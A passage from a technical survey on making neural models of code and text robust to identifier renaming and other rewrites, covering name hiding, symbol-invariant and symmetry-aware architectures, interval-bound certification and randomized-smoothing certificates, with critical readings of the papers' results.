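Suppose two programmers write the same function, which returns the product of its two arguments. One calls the arguments `width` and `height` and names the function `area`. The other calls them `price` and `quantity` and names it `totalCost`. A model that ignores names must predict the same function name for both, so it will get at least one wrong. If half of the functions with this body are called `area` and half `totalCost`, no model that ignores names can exceed 50% accuracy on them.

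Some bugs also show only in the names. If a function expects a width and then a height, the call `resize(height, width)` is probably a mistake, but `resize(VAR1, VAR2)` looks fine. Code search depends on names too, because a query in English has to match words in the code. For other tasks, such as finding the bug in the file-reading example, a model has to know which variables are the same, but not what they are called.

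Chirkova and Troshin measured how much names help a model by hiding only the rare ones. For code completion, where the model predicts the next element of a program, they kept either the 1,000 or the 10,000 most frequent names and replaced the rest with random placeholders. Keeping more names raised the mean reciprocal rank from 63.0 to 64.6 on Python and from 66.5 to 68.8 on JavaScript. Some of this gain comes from the scoring, which gives zero for the first occurrence of every hidden name. Hiding all names did substantially worse than hiding only rare ones.

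Hiding rare names can improve accuracy on unmodified code. A rare name appears only a few times in training, so its embedding stays close to its random starting value, while a placeholder appears thousands of times and gets a well-trained embedding. In the variable-misuse task, an ordinary model that replaced everything outside its vocabulary with UNK did better with 50,000 names than with the largest possible vocabulary, and models with placeholders for rare names did better still. Hiding only rare names is not a defence, however, because an attacker can still pick a frequent one.

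*Empirical Study of Transformers for Source Code* (2020) tested Transformers, the networks behind most current models of code, on code with every user-defined name hidden. The models still made meaningful predictions in variable misuse, function naming and code completion tasks. Hiding the names sometimes improved the results of a single network or of several combined.

How much hiding names hurts performance also depends on which names are hidden. *Which Features are Learned by CodeBert* (2023) hides the names of variables, defined methods and called functions, first separately and then together. *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* (2023) uses the same three categories and replaces names either with meaningless random strings such as `oe4yqk4cit2maq7t` or with shuffled existing names, which are misleading. Hiding the names of called functions is the most drastic step for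 a task like type inference, because it replaces a name like `parseInt`, which indicates the result's type, with a placeholder like `VAR7`.

### One stream per symbol

Ordinary networks differ in how much they depend on names. Yefet and colleagues attacked two graph networks on the variable-misuse task in C#. In one example, renaming a local variable from `destination` to `scsqbhj` made the network pick the wrong field in a different method. GGNN kept 58.0% of its correct answers under attack, while a newer network, GNN-FiLM, kept 83.6%, even though the attack took up to ten steps against GNN-FiLM and only three against GGNN. Yefet and colleagues suspect that GNN-FiLM makes more use of the program's structure. But a learned preference for structure does not guarantee that a network will withstand renaming.

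A network can instead be designed to be invariant to renaming. Two programs or formulas are alpha-equivalent if they differ only in the names of interchangeable symbols, such as local variables. One approach, from *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (2024), gives each of these symbols an embedding with two parts, a learned part that all of them share and a random part that tells them apart. As with random placeholders, the model's answer can change when the random part is drawn again.

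Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, remove the randomness. Their Symbol-Invariant Transformer processes several versions of the input side by side, one for each interchangeable symbol. In each version, or stream, one embedding marks the stream's own symbol and another marks all the other symbols. For the wage function, the streams would be:

| Stream | Input |
|---|---|
| `hours` | `OTHER = THIS * OTHER; return OTHER` |
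| `rate` | `OTHER = OTHER * THIS; return OTHER` |
| `total` | `THIS = OTHER * OTHER; return THIS` |

All streams share the same weights, so the network learns only two symbol embeddings, `THIS` and `OTHER`, however many symbols there are. It handles a symbol that never occurred in training by adding a stream.

A single stream loses information. In the `hours` stream, nothing shows that the variable before `=` is the same as the one after `return`. The network therefore combines the streams into an aggregated view. If $H_{i,p}$ is the vector that stream $i$ has computed at position $p$, and there are $k$ streams, the aggregated view is

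$$G_p=\begin{cases}H_{i,p} & \text{if symbol } i \text{ stands at position } p\\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{k}\displaystyle\sum_{j=1}^{k}H_{j,p} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Both occurrences of `total` thus carry vectors from the `total` stream, where the network could match them to each other. Each stream then draws on this view through attention, the mechanism by which Transformers pass information between positions.

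At the output, the network averages the streams' scores for ordinary tokens such as `return`. A symbol's score is the one its own stream gives the token `THIS`.

Let $f$ be any renaming that permutes the interchangeable symbols and leaves everything else alone, and let $M(x)$ be the network's output for input $x$. Işık and Li prove that

$$M(f(x))=f(M(x))$$

If the output contains symbols, they change names in the same way as in the input. If it contains none, it stays the same. The proof follows the streams through the network, and swapping `hours` and `rate` shows how it works:

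1. After the swap, the `rate` stream receives exactly the input that the `hours` stream received before, and the reverse. The `total` stream doesn't change.
2. Since all streams share the same weights, each one computes the same vectors as before, only under a different label.
3. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so the averages in $G$ stay the same. At the positions of symbols, $G$ takes its vectors from the relabelled streams, which hold the same values as before.
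4. The scores of ordinary tokens are averages and stay the same, while the score of each symbol moves with its stream.

The argument holds for any weights, trained or untrained, apart from rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

### Results on logic, and the cost

Işık and Li tested the network on copying strings and on two kinds of logic, but report no experiments on source code. Neither the network nor the baselines made any errors in copying. In propositional logic, the model receives a formula such as "a or b" and has to find truth values that satisfy it. In linear temporal logic, formulas also describe what must hold at later times, and the model has to produce a sequence of states that satisfies them.

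One experiment renamed the propositions in the training data so that they always appeared in the same order in the answer. Another cut the training set from 800,000 examples to 80,000. Each cell below gives the share of correct answers, followed by a measure of consistency under renaming for formulas with five propositions.

| Training data | Model | Propositional logic | Temporal logic |
|---|---|---|---|
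| Original | Ordinary | 95.6% / 76.0% | 98.2% / 91.8% |
| Fixed order | Ordinary | 41.6% / 10.7% | 34.1% / 40.9% |
| Fixed order | Alpha-renaming | 93.9% / 93.2% | 98.0% / 98.9% |
| Fixed order | Random embeddings | 93.3% / 93.0% | 95.9% / 98.3% |
| Fixed order | Symbol-Invariant | 98.0% / 100% | 98.2% / 100% |
| One-tenth | Ordinary | 63.3% / 53.3% | 87.5% / 85.6% |
| One-tenth | Alpha-renaming | 57.5% / 95.1% | 89.5% / 97.8% |
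| One-tenth | Symbol-Invariant | 70.4% / 100% | 93.5% / 100% |

The Symbol-Invariant Transformer is perfectly consistent, as the theorem requires. It also has the highest accuracy in each altered setting, by up to 7 points when data is limited. It cannot tell names apart, so it doesn't have to learn the same pattern separately for each one.

The Symbol-Invariant Transformer also handled more symbols than it had trained on. After training on at most five propositions, it was right on 97.6% of the propositional formulas in a validation set with ten. An ordinary Transformer trained on ten propositions scored 87.9%. On a wider test set with up to ten propositions and longer formulas, the Symbol-Invariant Transformer scored 95.1% on propositional logic and 90.5% on temporal logic. Without the aggregated view, these scores fell to 72.4% and 84.1%.

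Time and memory use grow with the number of symbols. Attention in an ordinary Transformer takes time proportional to $L^2$ for an input of $L$ tokens, and with $S$ streams, the time is proportional to $SL^2$. For a function of 400 tokens with 20 variables, each layer of per-stream attention compares 3.2 million pairs of positions instead of 160,000. On propositional logic, the average time per formula rose from 3.38 to 5.13 milliseconds as the number of propositions grew to ten. On temporal logic, memory use rose from 1.9 gigabytes with five propositions to 3.9 gigabytes with ten. Işık and Li say that the computational demands would be prohibitive for programs with hundreds of local variables.

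The network also cannot output a symbol that isn't in the input, because it creates its streams from the input. It could in principle classify a function or point to a misused variable, but not write code that needs a new variable. Işık and Li suggest reserving spare streams for new variables.

They also converted an ordinary trained Transformer to a version without the aggregated view. After one more pass through the training data, it scored 85.9% on the wider temporal-logic test, slightly higher than the same version trained from scratch. On propositional logic, it scored 70.1%, compared with 72.4% from scratch. It might therefore be possible to convert an existing model of code without retraining it from scratch, although nobody has shown this.

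### Whether augmentation can do the same

Işık and Li claim that neither data augmentation nor prompting alone can fix a model's sensitivity to names, and that the architecture has to change. Their results support only part of this claim.

The alpha-renaming baseline is an ordinary Transformer trained on randomly renamed formulas. With training data in a fixed order, this augmentation raises accuracy from 41.6% to 93.9% on propositional logic and from 34.1% to 98.0% on temporal logic, where the Symbol-Invariant Transformer scores only 0.3 points higher. Augmentation therefore recovers most of the lost average accuracy.

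It does not produce invariance, and the consistency scores make the remaining gap look smaller than it is. With five propositions there are 5! = 120 renamings of each formula. If the model gives $u$ different answers to them, after undoing the renaming, its score is

$$1-\frac{u-1}{120-1}$$

The average score of 93.2% on propositional logic corresponds to about nine different answers per formula, and the 98.9% on temporal logic corresponds to 2.4. An attacker needs only one renaming that leads to a wrong answer. It is unclear how often such a renaming exists, because a formula can have several correct solutions and different answers may all be right. Işık and Li do not report the share of formulas that the model solves under every renaming.

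The seq2seq models of Ramakrishnan and colleagues lost less F1 to the attack after training on rewritten programs, but even adversarial training did not eliminate the loss.

Numbering names by first occurrence makes any network exactly invariant to renaming, so the claim that only a change in architecture can help is too strong. Işık and Li's comparison doesn't include this method. The fixed-order experiment isn't a fair test of it, because the order came from the answers, which the model doesn't have at test time. A fair test would number the names in each formula from the input alone, in both training and testing.

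### Renamer and reordered instructions

Ankner, Renda and Carbin (2023) proposed *Renamer*, a Transformer that is invariant to renaming in code. They found that ordinary Transformers do not become invariant to renaming even when they train on tasks where names make no difference to the answer. On one such task, simulating a computer's processor, Renamer achieved a relative error reduction of between 24.79% and 52.8%. This shows that invariance can improve accuracy when names carry no evidence, but not how much it might reduce accuracy in tasks like method naming.

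Pei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics*, build in invariance to a different rewrite, the reordering of statements. Their model, SymC, starts from a program dependence graph, in which an edge joins two statements if one has to run before the other. Take these three statements:

```python
x = 2
y = 4
z = x + y
```

The first two each have an edge to the third but not to each other. Swapping them leaves the graph's connections unchanged, but swapping the first and the third changes them. A rearrangement that preserves all the connections is called an automorphism of the graph, and SymC's guarantee covers these.

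An ordinary Transformer gets order information from each token's position in the sequence. SymC instead adds a matrix of distances $D$ to its attention scores. For two statements, the matrix records how far each one is from their nearest common ancestor in the dependence graph. When an automorphism of the graph reorders the statements, it reorders the distances in the same way, so each statement keeps its vector in its new position. To make a prediction about the whole function, SymC can average the vectors, which gives the same result in any order.

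Pei and colleagues trained SymC from scratch and compared it with much larger pre-trained models. The table shows F1 before and after they reordered statements in the test programs, and the share of predictions that changed.

| Task and model | Before | After | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function naming, SymC | 36.3 | 36.3 | 0% |
| Function naming, WizardCoder | 33.9 | 34.6 | 14% |
| Function naming, Code Llama | 31.7 | 31.4 | 18% |
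| Function naming, GPT-4 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 43% |
| Defect prediction, SymC | 68.8 | 68.8 | 0% |
| Defect prediction, UniXcoder | 67.1 | 67.1 | 2.9% |
| Defect prediction, CodeBERT | 62.2 | 61.7 | 4.1% |

GPT-4 changed 43% of its predicted function names after the reorderings, yet its F1 rose slightly. The reorderings were not chosen to cause errors, so improved answers offset worsened ones. The percentages of changed answers therefore measure inconsistency, not attack success. Most of the other models also lost little or no F1, so invariance to these reorderings cannot by itself explain SymC's higher score.

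Comparing SymC with altered versions of itself gives better evidence that the design helps accuracy. On a task where the model predicts which region of memory an instruction uses, SymC outperformed a version with ordinary positions by 36.4% and a version that ignored order by 14.5%. All three had the same number of weights.

The automorphism condition is stricter than safety requires. If the third statement above were `z = x + 1`, swapping the first two would still be harmless. But only `x = 2` would have an edge to the third statement, so the swap would not be an automorphism and the theorem as stated would not cover it. The analysis that builds the graph also misses some harmless swaps because it treats any two statements that access memory as dependent. Pei and colleagues found that SymC's predictions did not change under the reorderings they tested.

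### What the guarantees leave out

SymC has no guarantee against renaming. Pei and colleagues tested it on six kinds of rewrite, including renaming, loop changes and unused statements. It outperformed code2seq by 30.8% and GPT-4 by 16.1%, but Code Llama outperformed SymC by 10%. They attribute Code Llama's lead to its better grasp of natural language, which helps in naming functions. If they are right, a model that uses names can outperform an invariant one even on rewritten code, at least when no one has chosen the rewrites to make it fail.

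Renaming would fit into the framework of Pei and colleagues, since it permutes the vocabulary. Adding dead code would not, because the framework requires every rewrite to have an inverse that applies to any program, and a statement can't be deleted from a program that doesn't contain it. The Symbol-Invariant Transformer's theorem doesn't cover dead code either, because it applies only to inputs that differ in names, and an unused declaration adds a stream and new positions.

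Guarantees of different kinds can also interfere with each other. If a preprocessor numbers variables by first occurrence, `x = 2; y = 4` becomes `VAR1 = 2; VAR2 = 4`. Swapping the statements first gives `VAR1 = 4; VAR2 = 2`. These are no longer the same two statements in a different order, so SymC's proof does not apply to the numbered code. Anyone who wants both guarantees needs a way of hiding names that does not depend on the order of the statements. (Certificates from random renamings, a further option, work with an ordinary classifier.)

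Names outside the hidden set remain visible. This is mostly an advantage for library functions, because an attacker cannot rename `parseInt` without breaking the program, which makes the name fairly reliable evidence. The attacker can still hide it by assigning the function to a local variable and calling that instead, but the preprocessor would then replace the variable's name, however misleading, with a neutral placeholder.

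Field names and text in strings are a greater risk than local variable names. An attacker who controls the whole program can rename a field everywhere, and anyone can add a print statement with a misleading message. In tests by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, both changes did more damage to seq2seq than renaming a local variable did. A defence that hides only local names would not stop either attack.

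## Proofs of robustness by bounding a set of rewrites

Hiding names gives a guarantee because the attacker's changes never reach the network. If the names stay in the input, the guarantee has to come from checking the trained network against every allowed rewrite. When there are few rewrites, running the network on each one can provide a complete proof. If all the answers are right, no attack that uses only these rewrites can succeed.

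Enumeration can reveal that a defence is much weaker than attacks suggest. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, trained small networks to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They allowed up to three typos per sentence, each replacing a character with one next to it on the keyboard. One network, trained against a gradient-guided text attack called HotFlip, classified 74.9% of the sentences correctly under that attack, but only 25.8% correctly under every combination of typos. A single sentence could have 1,436,026 variants, and allowing a fourth typo made enumeration infeasible.

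### Boxes instead of lists

Interval bound propagation covers all the variants in one calculation. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) used it for images, and two groups brought it to text in 2019: Huang and colleagues, and Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. The basic method has three steps:

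1. For each coordinate of a word's embedding, find the smallest and largest value among the allowed words. These ranges form a box that contains every allowed input.
2. Calculate, layer by layer, a range for every number in the network.
3. Compare the lowest possible score of the correct label with the highest possible score of each other label. If the correct label still wins, the prediction is certified.

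Most layers compute weighted sums. If $y=b+\sum_i a_i x_i$ and each $x_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the smallest possible $y$ is

$$\underline{y}=b+\sum_{a_i>0}a_i l_i+\sum_{a_i<0}a_i u_i$$

and swapping $l_i$ and $u_i$ gives the largest. For a function that never decreases, it is enough to apply the function to both ends of the range. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns the range from −1 to 2 into 0 to 2. The whole calculation costs about as much as two ordinary predictions.

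A certificate obtained this way is valid because the box contains every allowed input, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the network is vulnerable. Suppose an attacker can choose between two names with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), the network's score is $x_1+x_2$, and the answer is right if the score is above 0.5. Both names score 1, so the network is robust. But each coordinate of the box ranges from 0 to 1, so the score ranges from 0 to 2 over the box. The certificate fails because the score is below 0.5 near the corner (0, 0), which is not the embedding of either name.

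The box loses the information that $x_2$ is large whenever $x_1$ is small. Huang and colleagues avoid this loss in the first layer by passing each allowed input through it before taking the smallest and largest results. In the example, both results are 1, so the range is a single point and the certificate succeeds. Later layers receive only ranges, so the problem returns there. Jia and colleagues train an extra layer that transforms each word's embedding before they compute the box, so the box fits more tightly.

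Errors in the software can also invalidate a certificate. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) showed that earlier implementations of a different kind of certifier sometimes certified predictions that were not robust, and that attackers could exploit these implementations.

### Training on the bound

For any program or sentence, the true worst-case loss lies between two numbers that a computer can calculate:

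$$\text{loss found by an attack}\;\le\;\max_{x'\in\Delta(x)}L(w,x',y)\;\le\;\text{loss at the worst corner of the box}$$

Adversarial training reduces a lower bound on the model's worst-case loss over the allowed rewrites, and this bound can be small even when the worst-case loss is large. Certified training reduces an upper bound, so a small value guarantees that the worst-case loss is also small.

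Huang and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the upper bound. They begin with the ordinary loss alone and gradually raise the bound's weight to 75%. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, followed by the share of test examples for which the network classified every variant correctly. Variants could contain up to three changes per film-review sentence and two per news article.

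| Training | Reviews, typos | Reviews, synonyms | News, typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.8% / 10.3% | 84.8% / 69.8% | 89.5% / 65.1% |
| Data augmentation | 79.8% / 13.7% | 85.4% / 71.6% | 88.4% / 72.0% |
| Adversarial (HotFlip) | 79.0% / 25.8% | 85.0% / 74.6% | 90.5% / 81.6% |
| Certified | 74.2% / 73.1% | 81.7% / 76.5% | 87.6% / 87.1% |

Certified training beats adversarial training by 47 points against typos in reviews but by only 2 points against synonyms, where no sentence had more than 5,136 variants. Certified training lowers clean accuracy by 2 to 6 points compared with normal training.

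Jia and colleagues let the attacker replace every word of a film review with a similar one, which gives the median review 10³¹ variants. Certified training reached 75% accuracy under attack, compared with 8% for normal training and 35% for data augmentation.

### A language for describing transformations

Substitutions suit the box because every variant has the same length, so the words line up. Deleting a word shifts all the later ones. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, combined bounds with explicit search to cover both. They first defined a small language for stating what an attacker may do:

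$$S=\{(T_1,\delta_1),\dots,(T_n,\delta_n)\},\qquad T_i=(\varphi_i,f_i)$$

The pattern $\varphi_i$ matches the pieces of text that transformation $T_i$ may change, $f_i$ gives the possible replacements, and $\delta_i$ is the maximum number of times the attacker may apply $T_i$. Two transformations may not change the same piece. Suppose one transformation replaces "nice" with "pleasant" or "enjoyable", another swaps two adjacent vowels, and the attacker may apply each at most once. "This house is nice" then has six variants, including the original and "This huose is pleasant". The attacker can't also swap the vowels in "pleasant", because that word already comes from a replacement.

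Their training method, A3T, splits $S$ into transformations that it searches and transformations that it bounds. Zhang and colleagues chose the split by hand. They bounded substitutions and searched deletions, insertions, duplications and swaps. Training minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,L(w,x,y)+\lambda\max_{z\in A(x)}\bar L(w,z,y)$$

Here $A(x)$ contains two harmful variants that the search found, and $\bar L(w,z,y)$ is the upper bound on the loss over all allowed substitutions in $z$. The weight $\lambda$ grows during training. For a misspelt sentence, A3T might pick the two worst ways to delete a character, then enclose further typos of each result in a box.

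The maximum in this objective can be lower than the true worst-case loss, because the search may miss a harmful deletion, or higher, because the box may include impossible inputs. A3T therefore does not certify robustness. Zhang and colleagues instead enumerated all variants of the test examples, which limited the experiments to small sets. On news articles, for example, the attacker could change only the first 30 or 35 characters.

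The experiments used small convolutional networks, which look at a few neighbouring characters or words at a time, to classify news articles into four topics and film-review sentences as positive or negative. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under enumeration. The attacker could use each transformation twice in the first six rows and once in the last three.

| Task and transformations | Normal | Random variants | HotFlip | A3T with full search |
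|---|---|---|---|---|
| News: swap, substitute characters | 87.5 / 60.1 | 87.5 / 68.2 | 86.6 / 84.9 | 86.9 / 86.8 |
| News: delete, substitute characters | 87.5 / 62.5 | 87.4 / 69.4 | 85.8 / 82.7 | 87.6 / 86.2 |
| News: insert, substitute characters | 87.5 / 59.0 | 87.8 / 69.7 | 86.8 / 82.6 | 87.9 / 86.5 |
| Reviews: delete minor words, use synonyms | 82.4 / 64.4 | 80.0 / 66.0 | 80.8 / 68.3 | 79.9 / 71.2 |
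| Reviews: duplicate words, use synonyms | 82.4 / 47.9 | 81.5 / 49.7 | 80.8 / 56.0 | 79.0 / 62.7 |
| Reviews: all three word changes | 82.4 / 42.4 | 81.0 / 46.2 | 81.2 / 51.0 | 77.7 / 59.8 |
| Reviews: swap, substitute characters | 77.0 / 23.0 | 75.6 / 28.2 | 71.4 / 34.8 | 70.2 / 38.7 |
| Reviews: delete, substitute characters | 77.0 / 25.8 | 75.7 / 29.3 | 76.6 / 38.0 | 72.5 / 44.8 |
| Reviews: insert, substitute characters | 77.0 / 24.4 | 74.5 / 33.8 | 76.1 / 33.4 | 71.6 / 55.2 |

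(The published table has 48.7 instead of 38.7, but the gain printed beside it and the averages in the text fit only 38.7.)

A3T has the highest accuracy under enumeration in every row, on average 6.7 points above HotFlip training. Only about a third of this advantage comes from the bounds. A version of A3T that used HotFlip for its search differed from HotFlip training mainly in bounding the substitutions. Its accuracy was 2.4 points higher than HotFlip training's on average, but 5.1 points lower in one case. The rest of A3T's advantage comes from replacing HotFlip with a full search, which is practical only when there are few variants.

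Bounding all the transformations is possible when they all preserve length. With swaps and substitutions, bounding both did as well as A3T on news (86.9% under enumeration), but on reviews it reduced clean accuracy to 58.8%. Zhang and colleagues describe its 47.0% under enumeration on reviews as much lower than A3T's result, but that description does not match the table, so the comparison on reviews is unreliable.

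### Certificates for recurrent networks

A recurrent network such as an LSTM reads a text one word at a time and updates a list of numbers called its state. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni used this in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (2021) to bound the effects of insertions and deletions as well. Their method, ARC, draws boxes around states instead of word positions, so the variants don't need to line up word by word.

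In the phrase "to the movie", the attacker may delete "to" or "the", but not both, and may replace "movie" with "film" or "movies", which gives nine variants. If the attacker deletes one of the first two words, the network has read either "the" or "to" when it reaches the last word. ARC encloses the two resulting states in one box and continues from that box with another box around the three possible last words.

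In general, let $H^S_{i,j}$ be the set of states the network can be in after it has read $i$ words of a variant that correspond to the first $j$ words of the original, with all the transformations in $S$ used up. Then

$$H^{S}_{i,j}=\{\mathrm{LSTM}(x_j,h):h\in H^{S}_{i-1,j-1}\}\;\cup\;\bigcup_k\{\mathrm{LSTM}(v,h):v\in f_k,\;h\in H^{S-k}_{i-t_k,\,j-s_k}\}$$

The first part covers variants that keep word $j$. The second covers variants in which transformation $k$ has just replaced $s_k$ words with $t_k$ words. For a deletion, $s_k=1$ and $t_k=0$. Here $S-k$ is $S$ with one use of $k$ removed. ARC replaces each set with a box and each union with the smallest box that contains both parts. For example, joining the ranges 1 to 2 and 10 to 12 gives 1 to 12, which includes many states that no variant produces. This approximation keeps the number of steps proportional to the length of the text.

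The table gives clean accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under enumeration for an LSTM on film-review sentences, with up to two uses of each transformation.

| Training | Delete minor words, use synonyms | Duplicate words, use synonyms | Delete minor words, duplicate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.6 / 4.6 / 68.9 | 84.6 / 0.5 / 55.1 | 84.6 / 1.2 / 65.2 |
| Data augmentation | 84.0 / 5.5 / 74.4 | 84.7 / 0.3 / 61.5 | 84.5 / 0.4 / 68.3 |
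| HotFlip | 84.0 / 4.3 / 74.6 | 82.5 / 0.0 / 62.0 | 84.4 / 0.0 / 68.7 |
| ARC | 82.5 / 72.5 / 77.0 | 80.2 / 55.4 / 64.0 | 82.6 / 69.4 / 74.6 |

In the first column, the normally trained network is robust on 68.9% of the sentences, but ARC can certify only 4.6%. Training with HotFlip makes the network more robust without making it easier to certify. To get useful certificates, a developer therefore has to train the network on the bounds from the start, which here lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 4 points.

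Tighter bounds help with normally trained networks but take much longer to compute. On 100 sentences with up to three synonyms, POPQORN, an older method, certified 28% for a normally trained network, while ARC certified 5%. POPQORN took 12.7 minutes per sentence, and ARC took 0.17 seconds.

ARC is most useful where enumeration is impractical. Zhang and colleagues tested the network trained for two duplications and two synonym substitutions with five of each allowed, which gives some sentences about 10¹⁰ variants. At a thousand predictions a second, checking every variant of one such sentence would take nearly four months. ARC certified 41.7% of the test set, and HotFlip failed to break 67.6%, so the network's true robust accuracy lies between the two.

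ARC also extends to networks that read a sentence's grammatical tree, a structure closer to a program's syntax tree. The results were weaker, with clean accuracy of about 46% and certified accuracy between 17.1% and 30.9% on a task with five labels.

### What stands in the way for programs

All these experiments used English text, not programs. A search for preprints from 2024 to 2026 found no work that verifies a model of code by propagating bounds. The only certificate for code models it found, in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, relies on random sampling.

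One obstacle is that a renaming must change every occurrence of a variable in the same way. In the Java sorting function, `array` occurs nine times. 10,000 candidate names give 10,000 ways to rename it, but a box that treats each position separately covers 10³⁶ combinations, nearly all of them broken programs. The first-layer method of Huang and colleagues could avoid this, because the complete variants it passes through the layer could all be consistently renamed programs. After that layer, the ranges would no longer reflect that the nine changes belong together.

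Another difficulty is that a variable can take thousands of unrelated names, so its box would cover much of the embedding space. Jia and colleagues allowed at most eight replacements per word, all similar words whose embeddings may lie close together. Huang and colleagues found that the size of this region matters, as they could verify up to 33.2% more examples with embeddings that place synonyms closer together.

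If the attacker may use any name, even a perfect bound would add little, because replacing variable names with placeholders already guarantees that renaming cannot change the prediction. Bounds could add more for restricted sets of rewrites, such as renaming with only plausible names, or for rewrites that placeholders do not cover, such as inserting dead code.

Inserting dead code changes the program's length, and renaming can too, because models like CodeBERT split names into fragments. ARC can handle changes of length in an LSTM, but most current models of code are Transformers. In a Transformer that reads in both directions, an inserted line can change the vectors of all the other tokens, leaving no unchanged prefix to reuse. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) instead limits such changes by the number of symbols inserted, deleted or replaced. This limit suits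 typos better than renaming. A programmer would consider changing `array` to `ttypes` throughout the sorting function a single change, but it takes about 54 character edits.

Depth makes all these problems worse. Huang and colleagues tested only networks with a few layers and expected the bounds to loosen as layers are added. If each layer made the ranges 1.5 times too wide, they would be about 3.4 times too wide after three layers and 130 times after twelve. Recurrent networks have the same problem with long inputs, since each word adds another step. *STR-Cert* (2024), which certifies networks that read text in images, reports that precision declines as the text gets longer. Its Transformer avoids this decline by predicting all the characters in parallel, but its bounds still loosen with depth.

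Bielik and Vechev considered both kinds of proof for type inference in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, but reported neither. They thought the interval methods of Huang and Jia could be adapted to renaming, but called it an open problem to apply them to realistic networks at scale and with enough precision. They also suggested enumerating the renamings that remain after pruning.

With 10,000 candidate names and a thousand predictions a second, enumerating every combination takes 10 seconds if one name in the program can still affect the prediction, 28 hours if two can, and about 32 years if three can. The proof would cover only renaming. In a chain of models where later models take earlier models' answers as input, the proof would also have to cover the earlier models.

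## Certificates from voting over random renamings

Interval bounds loosen with every layer, so they are of little use for the deep Transformers now used in most models of code. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the network's outputs. It runs the model on many randomly altered copies of an input, returns the most common answer, and calculates from the vote margin how many changes an attacker would need to overturn that answer. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han et al., March 2026) applies randomized smoothing to programs. It describes its method, ENBECOME, as the first to establish certified robustness for neural code models. ENBECOME protected well against the attacks tested, but the paper's proof does not support the certificates it reports.

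### From random edits to a certified radius

Han and colleagues give the example of a C function, `av_fft_init`, that may return a pointer to memory that is no longer valid. CodeBERT finds the defect, but misses it after an attacker renames the parameters `nbits` and `inverse` to `mp3` and `CPUArchState`. ENBECOME treats every program it receives in the same way, whether or not someone has attacked it:

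1. It picks 90% of the identifiers at random.
2. It inserts, replaces or deletes random characters in each of them, making the same edit at every occurrence. For example, `nbits` might become `nbQits`.
3. It asks the model about the edited copy, and repeats the first two steps until it has 100 answers.
4. It returns the most common answer.
5. It estimates how large the majority would be over all possible copies, and calculates a certified radius from that.

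The method needs no training and no access to the model's weights. Let $p$ be the vote share, the probability that the model gives the correct answer on a random copy. A hundred queries give only an estimate of $p$, so ENBECOME calculates a lower bound $\underline{p}$ and an upper bound $\overline{p}$, each with a nominal error risk of 0.1%. Even if all 100 answers are correct, the lower bound is $0.001^{1/100}$, or about 93.3%.

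Suppose a program has $h$ identifiers, each copy leaves $k$ of them unedited, and the attacker renames $r$. The probability that a copy leaves at least one of the attacker's names unedited is

$$\beta=1-\binom{h-r}{k}\Big/\binom{h}{k}$$

ENBECOME certifies $r$ renamings if

$$\underline{p}-\beta\,\overline{p}>0.5$$

The attacker can influence only the copies that contain one of the new names. If the correct answer would still have more than half the votes without those copies, the attacker cannot change the majority vote. ENBECOME raises $r$ by one until this condition fails.

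With CodeBERT, the average radius was 1.63 for defect detection, where programs averaged 6.55 identifiers, and 2.39 for clone detection, where they averaged 8.20. On average, the radius covered 29% of a program's identifiers for defect detection and 31% for clone detection. A separate comparison of models lists CodeBERT's average radius on defect detection as 1.85 and its coverage as 22%, although the model's accuracy and the attack success rate under ALERT are the same in both sets of results.

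The meaning of the radius is also unclear. In the formal definition, a radius of $r$ means safety against changes to up to $r$ identifiers, but in the description of the algorithm it means safety against changes to fewer than $r$. Under the second meaning, a radius of 2 covers only one renaming, and both averages overstate the number of safe renamings by up to one.

### Edited names still carry the attacker's choice

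The proof assumes that each copy keeps $k$ names and masks the others. If the attacker changed only masked names, the original and attacked programs produce the same copy, so the model must give the same answer. This holds when masking replaces a name with a neutral placeholder, but ENBECOME only edits the name's characters, so the result depends on what the name was.

The perturbation rate sets the share of a name's characters that ENBECOME edits. At a rate of 30%, `nbits` receives one or two edits and `mp3` about one. The names have no characters in common, so turning one into the other takes five edits, and no edited version of `nbits` can match an edited version of `mp3`. The two programs therefore never produce the same copy, but the proof depends on cases where they do.

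A higher rate does not solve the problem. At 100%, a name receives as many edits as it has characters. If the position and operation of each edit are random, about half of the original characters remain. Han and colleagues tested rates of 30%, 60% and 100%, and recommend a moderate one. At a moderate rate, an attacker might look for a name that still misleads the model after a few edits, and such a name could affect all 100 copies.

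The paper also uses $k$ for both the number of identifiers that a copy perturbs and the number that it retains. If $k$ were the number perturbed, then perturbing nine of ten identifiers would make $\beta$ 90% for a single renaming, and no program could get a certificate. The positive radii therefore suggest that the calculation used the number of retained names, as if the perturbed names were truly hidden.

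Two earlier methods do hide what they claim to hide. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, removed most pixels of an image and marked each gap with a symbol that differs from every color. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, replaced words with the mask symbol that language models know from pre-training. Both groups trained their classifiers on these incomplete inputs, a step ENBECOME avoids. A model without this training may do poorly when names disappear, as code2vec did when Yefet and colleagues hid names only at test time. Light edits probably reduce ENBECOME's accuracy only slightly because they leave much of each name readable, but the proof requires that nothing of the name remains.

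### An attacker does not choose names at random

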